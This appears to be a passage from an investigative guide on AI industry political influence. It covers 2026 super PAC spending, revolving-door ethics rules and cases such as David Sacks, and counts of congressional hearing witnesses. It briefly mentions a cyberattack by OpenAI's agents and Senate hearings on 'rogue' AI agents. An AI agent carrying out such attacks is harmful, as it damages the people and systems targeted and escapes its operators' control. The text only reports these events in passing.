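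Meta concentrated on state elections. It announced plans to put $20 million into a super PAC based in California and $45 million into another group, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because these are planned amounts, an investigator would need state campaign finance records to see how much Meta actually gave and which candidates benefited. This spending could matter a good deal because states have passed most AI safety legislation so far.

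### The Bores primary

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, so his run for Congress tested whether the industry would punish a lawmaker for regulating it. Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him by February and $5.7 million by June, according to the Los Angeles Times and Common Dreams. The final figure was $8.3 million, according to a CNBC analysis of FEC filings cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent.

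UA.News calls Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic-backed", which is misleading given the restriction on Anthropic's gifts. But by February, Anthropic's employees had given Bores's campaign $168,500 of their own money, and one researcher had put $50,000 into Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that backed him.

The totals for this race also differ slightly. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks for and against Bores, while CNBC's figures total about $23.3 million. An investigator could resolve the difference by adding up the two committees' expenditure reports.

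Bores lost even though the committee supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. Without that $15 million, he might have lost by much more. The attacks might have caused his four-point loss to Lasher, or they might have helped him by making him famous. In February, Bores said that the industry's open hostility had been "nothing but a benefit so far". One result is not enough to tell what effect the spending had, particularly as each side may have spent more because the other did.

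The race is better evidence of what donors were willing to do than of whether the prospect of such spending changed any bill. Other lawmakers could see that sponsoring an AI safety law might bring $8 million in attack ads, and that safety advocates might spend even more to defend them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, argued after the November election that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. But the network's attack on Bores also mobilised safety advocates, NDTV Profit reports.

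### Why the advertisements leave out AI

Think Big's mailings about Bores's past work for Palantir accused him of hypocrisy over immigration enforcement. Bores said the claims were false and that he had left Palantir because of its work with the immigration agency, ICE. One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir and supported the administration's border crackdown, so opposition to the company's immigration work is unlikely to explain the campaign.

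An outside group gets more votes for its money by running ads about what voters care about most. In a Texas Republican primary, American Mission praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. AI would have been a poor subject for such ads because 56 percent of respondents viewed it negatively in an NBC News poll cited by Common Dreams.

Safety-minded groups have more reason to mention AI because their position is popular. The Spokesman-Review reported that Public First planned ads about Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips away from China and about Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety.

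When an ad does not mention AI, a victory for the candidate it supports is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Investigators also cannot identify AI money by watching such ads, so they have to start with the name of the committee that paid for them.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, attacking critics of the industry and helping friendly candidates in both parties. They spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

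The two networks also share people. Josh Vlasto is a strategist for Leading the Future and works on communications for Fairshake. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025. But the networks have not always backed the same candidates. In 2024, Fairshake spent $2.3 million helping a Democrat defeat Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and in 2026 Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 supporting her.

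Fairshake faced much weaker opposition than Leading the Future did. AI safety advocates had wealthy donors, and more voters cared about AI. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project told MarketWatch, in remarks relayed by Newmoney.gr, that most people rarely come across cryptocurrency but see AI all the time. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that opposes corporate influence, said that candidates did not want Leading the Future's support. Both men criticize the industry, but the network's spending fits their account. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

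Fairshake was still much larger in 2026, spending $166 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and key individuals. That total isn't directly comparable to Fairshake's spending because it measures donations to super PACs and nonprofits, and it probably includes the $40 million that Anthropic barred from election use.

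### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. NDTV Profit reported these figures before two of Leading the Future's races had been called, so that group could have as many as 43 winners.

Forty-one out of 48 is a win rate of 85 percent, the same as Fairshake's in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the candidates Fairshake favoured won 52 of the 61 races on which it spent at least $100,000. But Fairshake's winners included 12 in battleground races, while Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who already seemed likely to win. All eight general election candidates that Leading the Future announced in September were in races that the Cook Political Report rated uncompetitive.

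If 40 of the 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without any ads, and the other eight had an even chance, an average of 42 would win without them. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a network could achieve the same record without changing any result. Public First's lower win rate is equally poor evidence that its ads failed, since it may have chosen harder races.

An investigator should use ratings published before the election to decide which seats were safe, because any loss can be called a gamble afterwards. The Daily Caller News Foundation's article, for instance, describes Graham's defeat in South Carolina as one of Leading the Future's "bigger gambles", although the race was one of eight that Cook had considered uncompetitive. She received 46.5 percent of the vote. Flint also lost in Montana. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple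 GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described that seat as reliably Republican.

Money spent before the primary can still matter a good deal in a safe seat, because the primary often decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But many of its candidates had other advantages. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes two of them, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, as front-runners with President Trump's endorsement. Melissa Bean won a contested Democratic primary in Illinois with more than $1.1 million from Think Big, but cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped her.

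Public First's most significant winners were probably Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of AI laws in their states. They can now propose similar laws in the House. Public First sent $3 million to a separate committee supporting Wiener, so a search for ads bought in Public First's own name would miss that money. As with Leading the Future's winners, we cannot tell from the result whether he needed it.

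The winners also don't necessarily share their supporters' views. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah received about $1.1 million in support from Think Big and then called for federal guardrails on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. The money may still have bought access to these politicians, which can help a company block or weaken a bill. Research on whether contributions buy votes is a better guide to the money's influence than a list of winners.

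### Checking the totals

Press reports of the money spent on Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, while Citation Needed, using FEC data, gives $5.2 million. The figures differ mostly because they count different committees. The lowest covers only American Mission, and most of the gap between it and the highest is Building the Future's $2.51 million.

The totals for whole networks vary for similar reasons. For Leading the Future, the main figures are:

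| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Money that the network says it and its nonprofits raised in late 2025 | NOTUS |
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the lead committee in 2025 | Leading the Future |
| $75.5 million | Receipts of the lead committee through March 2026 | Transformer |
| $80.8 million | Receipts of three committees, added together | Citation Needed |
| $37.3 million | Independent expenditures in 50 federal races | Citation Needed |
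| At least $54 million | Midterm spending reported after the election | NDTV Profit |

The $80.8 million probably counts a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big twice, since the outside donors that Citation Needed names gave only about $75.9 million. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) summarizes every super PAC's finances and is useful for checking such figures, but adding up the receipts of affiliated committees would again count transfers between them twice.

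The $37.3 million is the best measure of what the network spent directly on federal candidates. The higher post-election figure may also include spending on state races, such as the one in Florida, and on advertising by Build American AI, though NDTV Profit gives no breakdown.

Public First's $63 million is its own figure and needs the same caution. CNBC counted $39 million in independent expenditures through October 20 by groups that favour stronger safeguards. Spending in the last two weeks of the campaign would explain some of the gap, and the nonprofit's issue ads and state races might explain more. Until someone reconciles these figures with the filings, it is unsafe to conclude that Public First outspent Leading the Future on federal candidates by $9 million, as the post-election totals suggest.

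## Tracing job moves between government and AI companies

Hiring gives companies another way to reach lawmakers and officials. A developer may recruit someone who used to write AI policy, or an investor in AI companies may take a government job writing it. Employers usually announce these moves, so they are easy to find. Working out whether a move changed a policy is harder, because an investigator has to know which rules applied to the person, what they owned and what they did in each job.

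### The American rules

Federal law mostly restricts what departing officials may do in a new job, rather than which job they can take. Section 207 of the US criminal code sets cooling-off periods, during which a former official may not contact certain parts of government to influence a decision on someone else's behalf. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. Senior congressional staff also wait a year, although for House staff the ban covers only their old office or committee. Senior executive branch officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, or for two years if they were cabinet secretaries or of similar rank. A separate, permanent ban covers only matters with specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, that the official personally worked on.

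These rules leave a lot of room for lobbying on AI safety legislation. The permanent ban rarely applies, because a bill that covers every frontier developer is not normally a matter with specific parties. The one-year ban on executive branch officials does not cover lobbying Congress. A White House adviser could help write the administration's position on preemption, join a developer the following week and lobby senators about it. Some presidents have imposed stricter pledges on their appointees, so an investigator should also check any pledge the official signed.

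Section 208 bars executive branch officials from taking part in matters that would affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An official with such a conflict of interest can sell the asset, stay out of the matter, or get an ethics waiver. For the usual kind of waiver, whoever appointed the official decides in writing that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Section 208 does not cover members of Congress and their staff, who answer to their own chamber's ethics rules.

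A special government employee is a temporary official who can keep a private job while working for the government for up to 130 days in any 12 months. Section 208 applies to these employees too. But when David Sacks, a venture capitalist, took such a post to advise President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, Fortune (2024) reported that he would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly.

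### Checking one person

An investigator can check a job move in five steps:

1. Find the dates on which the person started and left each job, because they determine when a cooling-off period ends. Lobbying reports list a new lobbyist's earlier government posts, but many people who work on policy at an AI company never register as lobbyists.
2. Establish the person's duties. A title such as "senior adviser" does not show whether they worked on a particular bill.
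3. Look for their holdings. Senior US officials file public financial reports, which give values in broad ranges. Special government employees often file confidential ones.
4. Read any waiver or recusal agreement closely, since it may cover some companies or decisions and not others.
5. Search for later contacts with government, in lobbying reports and in published lists of officials' meetings.

The same steps would work for Cédric O, the former French digital minister who later advised the AI company Mistral, or for a congressional fellow paid by a philanthropy.

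### David Sacks

Sacks is the best-documented case, but the public documents still leave out the most important numbers. After his appointment, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Weiss (2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

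The White House gave him waivers for both of his subjects. According to The Lever, the cryptocurrency waiver, dated March 5, 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability", which are decisions that affect a whole industry, such as a rule for all exchanges. Under those terms, he would not have been allowed to work on an investigation of one exchange in which he held shares. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that the waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his government service.

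Nobody outside the government can properly check that judgement, because Sacks's public filings, according to the same investigation, omit the value of the stakes he kept and the dates he sold the others. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Times that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and that his insights were invaluable to the president's technology agenda.

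The Revolving Door Project goes further in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accusing Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. He presided over a loosening of limits on AI chip shipments to China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. But Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for that change for months, and the president supported it. To show that Sacks's investments mattered, a critic would need to find a decision that helped a company he partly owned and that the administration probably would not have made without him. His undisclosed holdings make such influence hard to prove or rule out.

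The dispute over how many days Sacks worked is narrower and should be easier to settle. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking him how many days he had served. He had said he wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website. With about 260 weekdays in a year, a half-time schedule would have reached the 130-day cap in almost exactly 12 months. Sacks left the role in March 2026, 14 months into the administration, and said he had now used his 130 days. The cap counts days worked, not the length of the appointment, so his account is plausible, but only a log of his days could confirm it.

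After leaving the post, Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and said he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen, according to Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days*. Outside members of such councils are usually special government employees too, so an investigator should look for new waivers.

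### Other moves in Washington

Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a senior White House adviser on AI, and the firm later became one of the main funders of Leading the Future. Brady (2026) reported his departure in June in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* and noted that the controversy over his appointment in 2024 was about his support for skilled immigration. His link to the firm is a reason to check whether he kept a stake in its funds and which decisions he worked on, but it is not evidence that he favoured the firm while in government. His next employer also matters, because any cooling-off period would start when he left.

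Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That post needs Senate confirmation, so unlike Sacks he had to file a public financial report and an ethics agreement on how he would handle conflicts of interest. New officials must also normally stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year. A critic who thinks he favoured Scale AI can compare its federal contracts with those commitments.

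Anthropic has hired former Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and Dario Amodei publicly rejected the accusation. Chhabra served in an administration that restricted chip exports, and Anthropic supports tight restrictions, but he may have supported them before the company offered him a job. Better evidence of improper influence would be a decision he made in office, during job talks, that departed from his earlier position.

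### The British system

Former ministers in Britain must seek advice before they start a new job, but the advice is not legally binding. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice until the government closed it on October 13, 2025. Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, now advises former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission advises the most senior officials, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*.

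Under the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, Magnus considers whether a job could look like a reward for past favours, whether the minister's inside knowledge would give the employer an unfair advantage, and whether there is any other reason for public concern. Former cabinet members normally wait three months before starting work, and former ministers may not lobby the government for two years. Magnus can advise a longer delay or, in exceptional cases, call a job unsuitable. He publishes his advice once the job is public, giving investigators a dated record of the conditions.

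The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards considered 61 applications between October 2025 and the end of March 2026, according to his annual report (2026). If a former minister breaks the rules, he writes to them, generally publishes the letter, and may also tell the prime minister. Lord Pickles, a former chair of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), had called the committee "toothless". The rules for ministers did not change when it closed.

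Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, applied under the old system. ACOBA published its advice on his paid advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, days before it closed. His government had set up the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most capable models, so the posts raised the question of whether the companies were rewarding him for decisions in office or seeking access to government. Sunak told ACOBA that he would not advise the companies on British policy and would give his pay to charity. His two-year lobbying ban ended in July 2026, so investigators cannot treat his meetings with ministers after that date as possible breaches. He still may not use privileged information from his time in office, a duty that has no end date.

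The rules did not cover George Osborne's move to OpenAI. Osborne, a former chancellor, left office in 2016 and had to seek ACOBA's advice on jobs he took in the next two years, as Whiffen describes. That period had ended more than seven years before OpenAI hired him in December 2025 to work with national governments. The published lists of ministers' meetings are the best place to look for his contacts. Britain's lobbying register would not help much, because it covers consultants who lobby for clients and not a company's own staff. After almost a decade out of office, he may be more useful to OpenAI for his experience of how finance ministries work than for his connections, although it is reasonable to infer that the company wanted those connections.

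The rules may change. In March 2026, the government ordered a review after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, its former ambassador to the United States, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*. In July, the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended stronger job rules and a wider lobbying register, and said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). The decision then fell to an incoming prime minister. In November, the Institute for Government was still arguing for reform in *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*.

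### What a connection is worth

Individual cases cannot show whether employers are paying for expertise or for access. The best general evidence comes from *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), which found that, among former congressional staff who had become lobbyists, those who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue after that senator left office.

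The study's design is persuasive because a lobbyist who knows health policy still knows it after a senator retires, so a sudden fall in revenue suggests that clients had been paying for the connection to the senator. In a working-paper version, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2011) used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to track each lobbyist's revenue every six months. They compared lobbyists whose former boss had left with those whose former boss was still serving in the same party and chamber. Revenue showed no clear trend before the departure, fell in the first six months after it, and was still 20 percent lower three years later.

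The fall was about $182,000 a year for the median former staff member. This figure measures the value of lobbying contracts, not salary. The researchers credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract they worked on, even when several colleagues shared it.

The value of a connection also depended on the politician's power. Lobbyists' revenue fell by 36 percent when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and by 31 percent when the senator sat on Appropriations. Lobbyists connected to senators on neither committee had no measurable loss. For the House, the researchers found no clear effect overall, but a 35 percent fall for lobbyists connected to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. They did not separately test the commerce committees, which handle much of the AI legislation in Congress.

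The results rest on 88 lobbyists at outside lobbying firms whose senator left office. Policy staff inside a developer may differ. The study also has no direct evidence that clients got the laws they wanted. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, and expertise and other contacts could explain much of that.

The finding is evidence against the simplest suspicion about Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration, which is that the company wanted their political connections. Chhabra and Kelly joined after their party had lost the White House, when their access to the executive branch had presumably lost much of its value. Their contacts among congressional Democrats may be worth more now that the party has won both chambers.

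The study does support cooling-off periods. If a connection is valuable only while the politician holds power, it may lose much of its value while a former aide waits out the period.

### The case for hiring from industry

Governments need people who understand how developers train and test AI models, and many of those people work for AI companies or own shares in them. The Institute for Government argues that movement between business and government improves policy and brings skills into the civil service. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues add that the prospect of a well-paid job later may attract able people to congressional posts that pay badly. Very strict rules on such moves could increase the industry's influence, because an office with no technical staff has to rely more on companies' free explanations and draft text.

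This is a good argument for hiring someone like Sacks, but a weaker one for letting him keep his investments, since he would have known just as much about AI after selling them. Magnus advises British ministers that the most effective way to remove a conflict is to sell the asset or hand it to a manager who runs it without the minister's knowledge. He thinks this is particularly relevant to ministers in departments with wide economic responsibilities, including the technology department.

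But some people would refuse the job rather than sell their investments. The letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites reports that the White House scaled back Sacks's role because he did not want to give up Craft Ventures. Stakes in private companies can also be hard to sell quickly at a fair price. If the government wants such a person badly enough, it could still grant the waiver but publish the approximate value of each holding it covers and the date of every promised sale. Outsiders could then judge whether the remaining investments were substantial.

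## Counting who testifies on AI

Witnesses at a hearing usually speak in public, unlike lobbyists and former officials, who mostly talk to lawmakers in private. The hearing record gives witnesses' names and employers, so anyone can count how many work for AI companies. The count depends heavily on how the person counting classifies witnesses, and it doesn't show why a committee invited one person and not another.

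### How Congress chooses witnesses

Witnesses need an invitation to testify before a congressional committee. Committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who take one side.

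The minority party also has a right to call witnesses of its choice on at least one day of hearings, if most of its members on the committee ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls this House rule a "backstop", because the majority normally agrees to invite the minority's choices after some negotiation. Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair sets the date and decides whether its witnesses appear alone or in a panel. The committee does not have to subpoena a minority witness who declines to appear.

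The public record seldom shows why a committee invited a witness. *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), the record of a September 2025 hearing on AI, labels Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution as the minority witness. It shows which party invited her, but not who suggested her or whom else the staff considered.

Staff who have to fill a panel quickly will presumably start with people they know or have already seen testify. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, and the New York City Council five days later. An organisation that regularly briefs staff probably improves its experts' chances of being invited, even if it never asks.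 To confirm this in a particular case, an investigator would need the staff's emails or their own account of how they chose the witnesses.

### State and city hearings

In many state legislatures, people can sign up to support or oppose a bill. Illinois lets anyone file a witness slip as a proponent, as an opponent or with no position. In California, committee analyses list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. Unlike federal lobbying reports, these records show which side a company took. But the number of names on each side mostly measures how well that side organised, since a trade association can ask hundreds of members to sign up. The committee still decides who gets more than a few seconds to speak.

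City councils can also pressure companies to testify. Senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council in October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena. A simple count of industry witnesses would include all four companies as evidence of industry access, even though three apparently did not want to testify.

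### Recounting the Oversight of AI hearings

Rachel Leach's study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, concludes that the participants in six "Oversight of AI" hearings "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach listed each witness's affiliation and assigned each witness a category, such as academia or the technology industry. She then coded 15 hours of testimony for recurring themes.

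Her totals conflict. She writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, but she later writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. Leaving out the four witnesses at the hearing on journalism and New Hampshire's secretary of state would give sixteen, which may explain the smaller number, but she does not explain it. Ten would be a majority of sixteen (63 percent) but not of 21 (48 percent).

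The industry share also depends on what to do with people who have more than one affiliation:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only those coded solely as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio | 10 | 48% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell | 11 | 52% |
| Also Helen Toner and William Saunders, coded as formerly industry | 13 | 62% |

Leach put Marcus and Bengio in both academia and industry. Coding them as academics only seems better for a study of industry influence, and it lowers the industry share from 48 to 38 percent, or from 52 to 43 percent if Mitchell stays in the industry count. Both men have had business interests, but Bengio had signed a 2023 public letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Saunders had left OpenAI and came to the Senate to warn about the company.

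The eight remaining industry witnesses also had differing interests. Only Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies whose main business was training frontier models. Three others ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media, and some could gain customers from strict rules on deepfakes.

### The wider baseline

Whether 38 percent is high depends on who normally testifies. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) classified 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 by the type of organisation they came from. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses. About 17 percent came from companies, trade associations and farm groups combined, and 8 percent came from think tanks and universities.

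Under these categories, 11 of the 21 witnesses in Leach's appendix (52 percent) came from business, counting eight from technology companies and three media executives and lobbyists. That is about three times the usual share. But seven (33 percent) came from universities and research centres, about four times the usual share. The main shortfall was in government witnesses. Federal, state, local and congressional witnesses made up 45 percent of the long-run total but only one of the 21 at the AI hearings.

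If we remove government witnesses from both counts, business supplied 31 percent of the remaining witnesses over the long run and 55 percent at the AI hearings. Business was still overrepresented, though by less than the raw shares suggest. The comparison is rough because Ban and colleagues' total includes nomination and oversight hearings, where officials appear more often, and because 21 witnesses is a small sample.

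They also measured how much "analytical" information each type of witness offered, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could show to be false, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. As a proxy, they used keywords in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these keywords, while ordinary citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was modest, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. Keywords don't measure accuracy, so a company's mistaken forecast could score as well as a correct one.

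Committees invited researchers and officials at higher rates to hearings that explored a subject, and trade associations, unions and membership groups at higher rates to hearings on a specific bill. An investigator who sees more trade groups at this year's AI hearings than at last year's should therefore check whether the committees had moved on to considering specific bills.

Congress's own expertise also affects who testifies. In 1995, a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. Afterwards, the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal research invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Committees may need some experts on staff to find good ones outside Congress.

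The witness lists will probably change again in 2027. Democrats will control Congress while Donald Trump remains president, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so the committees will have new chairs. Ban and colleagues found that when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, committees invited fewer federal officials, especially on the president's priorities, and more people from think tanks and universities. An increase in AI researchers testifying next year therefore wouldn't by itself show that safety-minded donors have gained influence.

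### Four recent hearings

The table applies the same business category to four hearings from 2025 and 2026. The witness names come from the House Oversight Committee's record, Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025), Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026) and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

| Hearing | Business witnesses | Other witnesses |
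|---|---|---|
| House, May 21, 2025: AI regulation | US Chamber of Commerce; General Catalyst, a venture capital firm | AI Now Institute; R Street Institute |
| House, September 17, 2025: the future of AI | Consumer Technology Association | Foundation for American Innovation; Brookings Institution |
| House, June 4, 2026: AI and cybersecurity | Google; Frontier Model Forum; Corridor Security | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
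| Senate, September 30, 2026: attacks by AI agents | Dragos, a cybersecurity company | METR; Apollo Research; AI Futures Project; Georgetown University |

Seven of the 16 witnesses (44 percent) came from business, compared with 52 percent at the Oversight of AI hearings. These four hearings are not a random sample, so the difference may not be meaningful. Google, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, was the only frontier developer to send a witness.

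Counting witnesses by employer can hide how a panel leaned. At the May 2025 hearing, the main dispute was over a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce supported it, and so did Thierer, who does not work for a business. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies. Only Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, spoke against the moratorium. Two of the four witnesses represented business, but three wanted less state regulation or a national system in its place.

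The September 2026 panel leaned the other way. METR and Apollo Research both test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked Congress to make developers give independent researchers the same access as employees. Such a law could create more work for organisations like his, so it is worth checking the proposal with someone who would not benefit, although people who don't test models may know less about testing. For House witnesses, Truth in Testimony disclosures can also reveal interests that a job title does not.

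An investigator should also check each witness list against the official record. The database entry in POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two witnesses, both from think tanks, for a House Judiciary hearing on April 2, 2025. But the documents on the same page include written questions for four people, so there were probably two more witnesses.

### Meetings outside the count

Witness counts miss some of the most important conversations. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that these gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate never released a full record. Both had objected to the closed format at the time.

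Safety advocates get private meetings too. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for September 16, 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). His speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer; Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. Companies and advocates can also send written comments to federal agencies. A fair comparison of access would have to cover all these channels, but records of private meetings are usually poor.

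### Following one witness over time

Following one person across several hearings can reveal more than counting everyone at one. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, the Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be disastrous.

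This was probably largely a reversal, since a licence is a form of prior approval. But the system Cruz described and invited Altman to condemn was broader and more burdensome than the one Altman had proposed in 2023. Altman had then called for licences only above a certain level of capability, and had warned against stopping innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers.

In the meantime, Republicans had won the Senate and the White House, Chinese developers had become stronger competitors, and OpenAI had much more revenue to protect. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind. We can't tell from the two transcripts which of these mattered most. An investigator could learn more from what OpenAI asked for in writing during the same months, because those requests weren't answers to senators' questions.

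In September 2026, Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, said that he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. The spokesperson also said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks and wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI was still reaching lawmakers, but the public had no new testimony from Altman to compare with his earlier answers.

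### Why shared language does not prove influence

Leach identifies three framings that industry witnesses used and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Her larger claim is that these beliefs made it harder for senators to consider limits on the technology.

The order of the hearings weakens some of Leach's examples. William Dally of Nvidia said in September 2023 that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it in May, four months before Dally testified. Senator Chris Coons also spoke in May about China building AI that reinforced Communist Party values. Leach quotes two industry statements about foreign competition, from Dally and from Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of Deep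 Media, who testified almost a year after Coons spoke. Neither senator could have picked up these ideas from that testimony. They might have heard them earlier from lobbyists, but both ideas were common in the press.

Her example about benefits is better. In May 2023, Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's productive uses without the qualification. This fits her account, though people often mention cancer and climate change when they praise AI. The largest claim about benefits came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the letter calling for a pause. He estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

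Senators also tend to hear from people who already agree with them, because chairs choose most of the witnesses. Hawley announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design the day before his September 2026 hearing. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability for developers. Someone who read the transcript and then the bill might mistakenly think that Ohm's testimony had persuaded Hawley.

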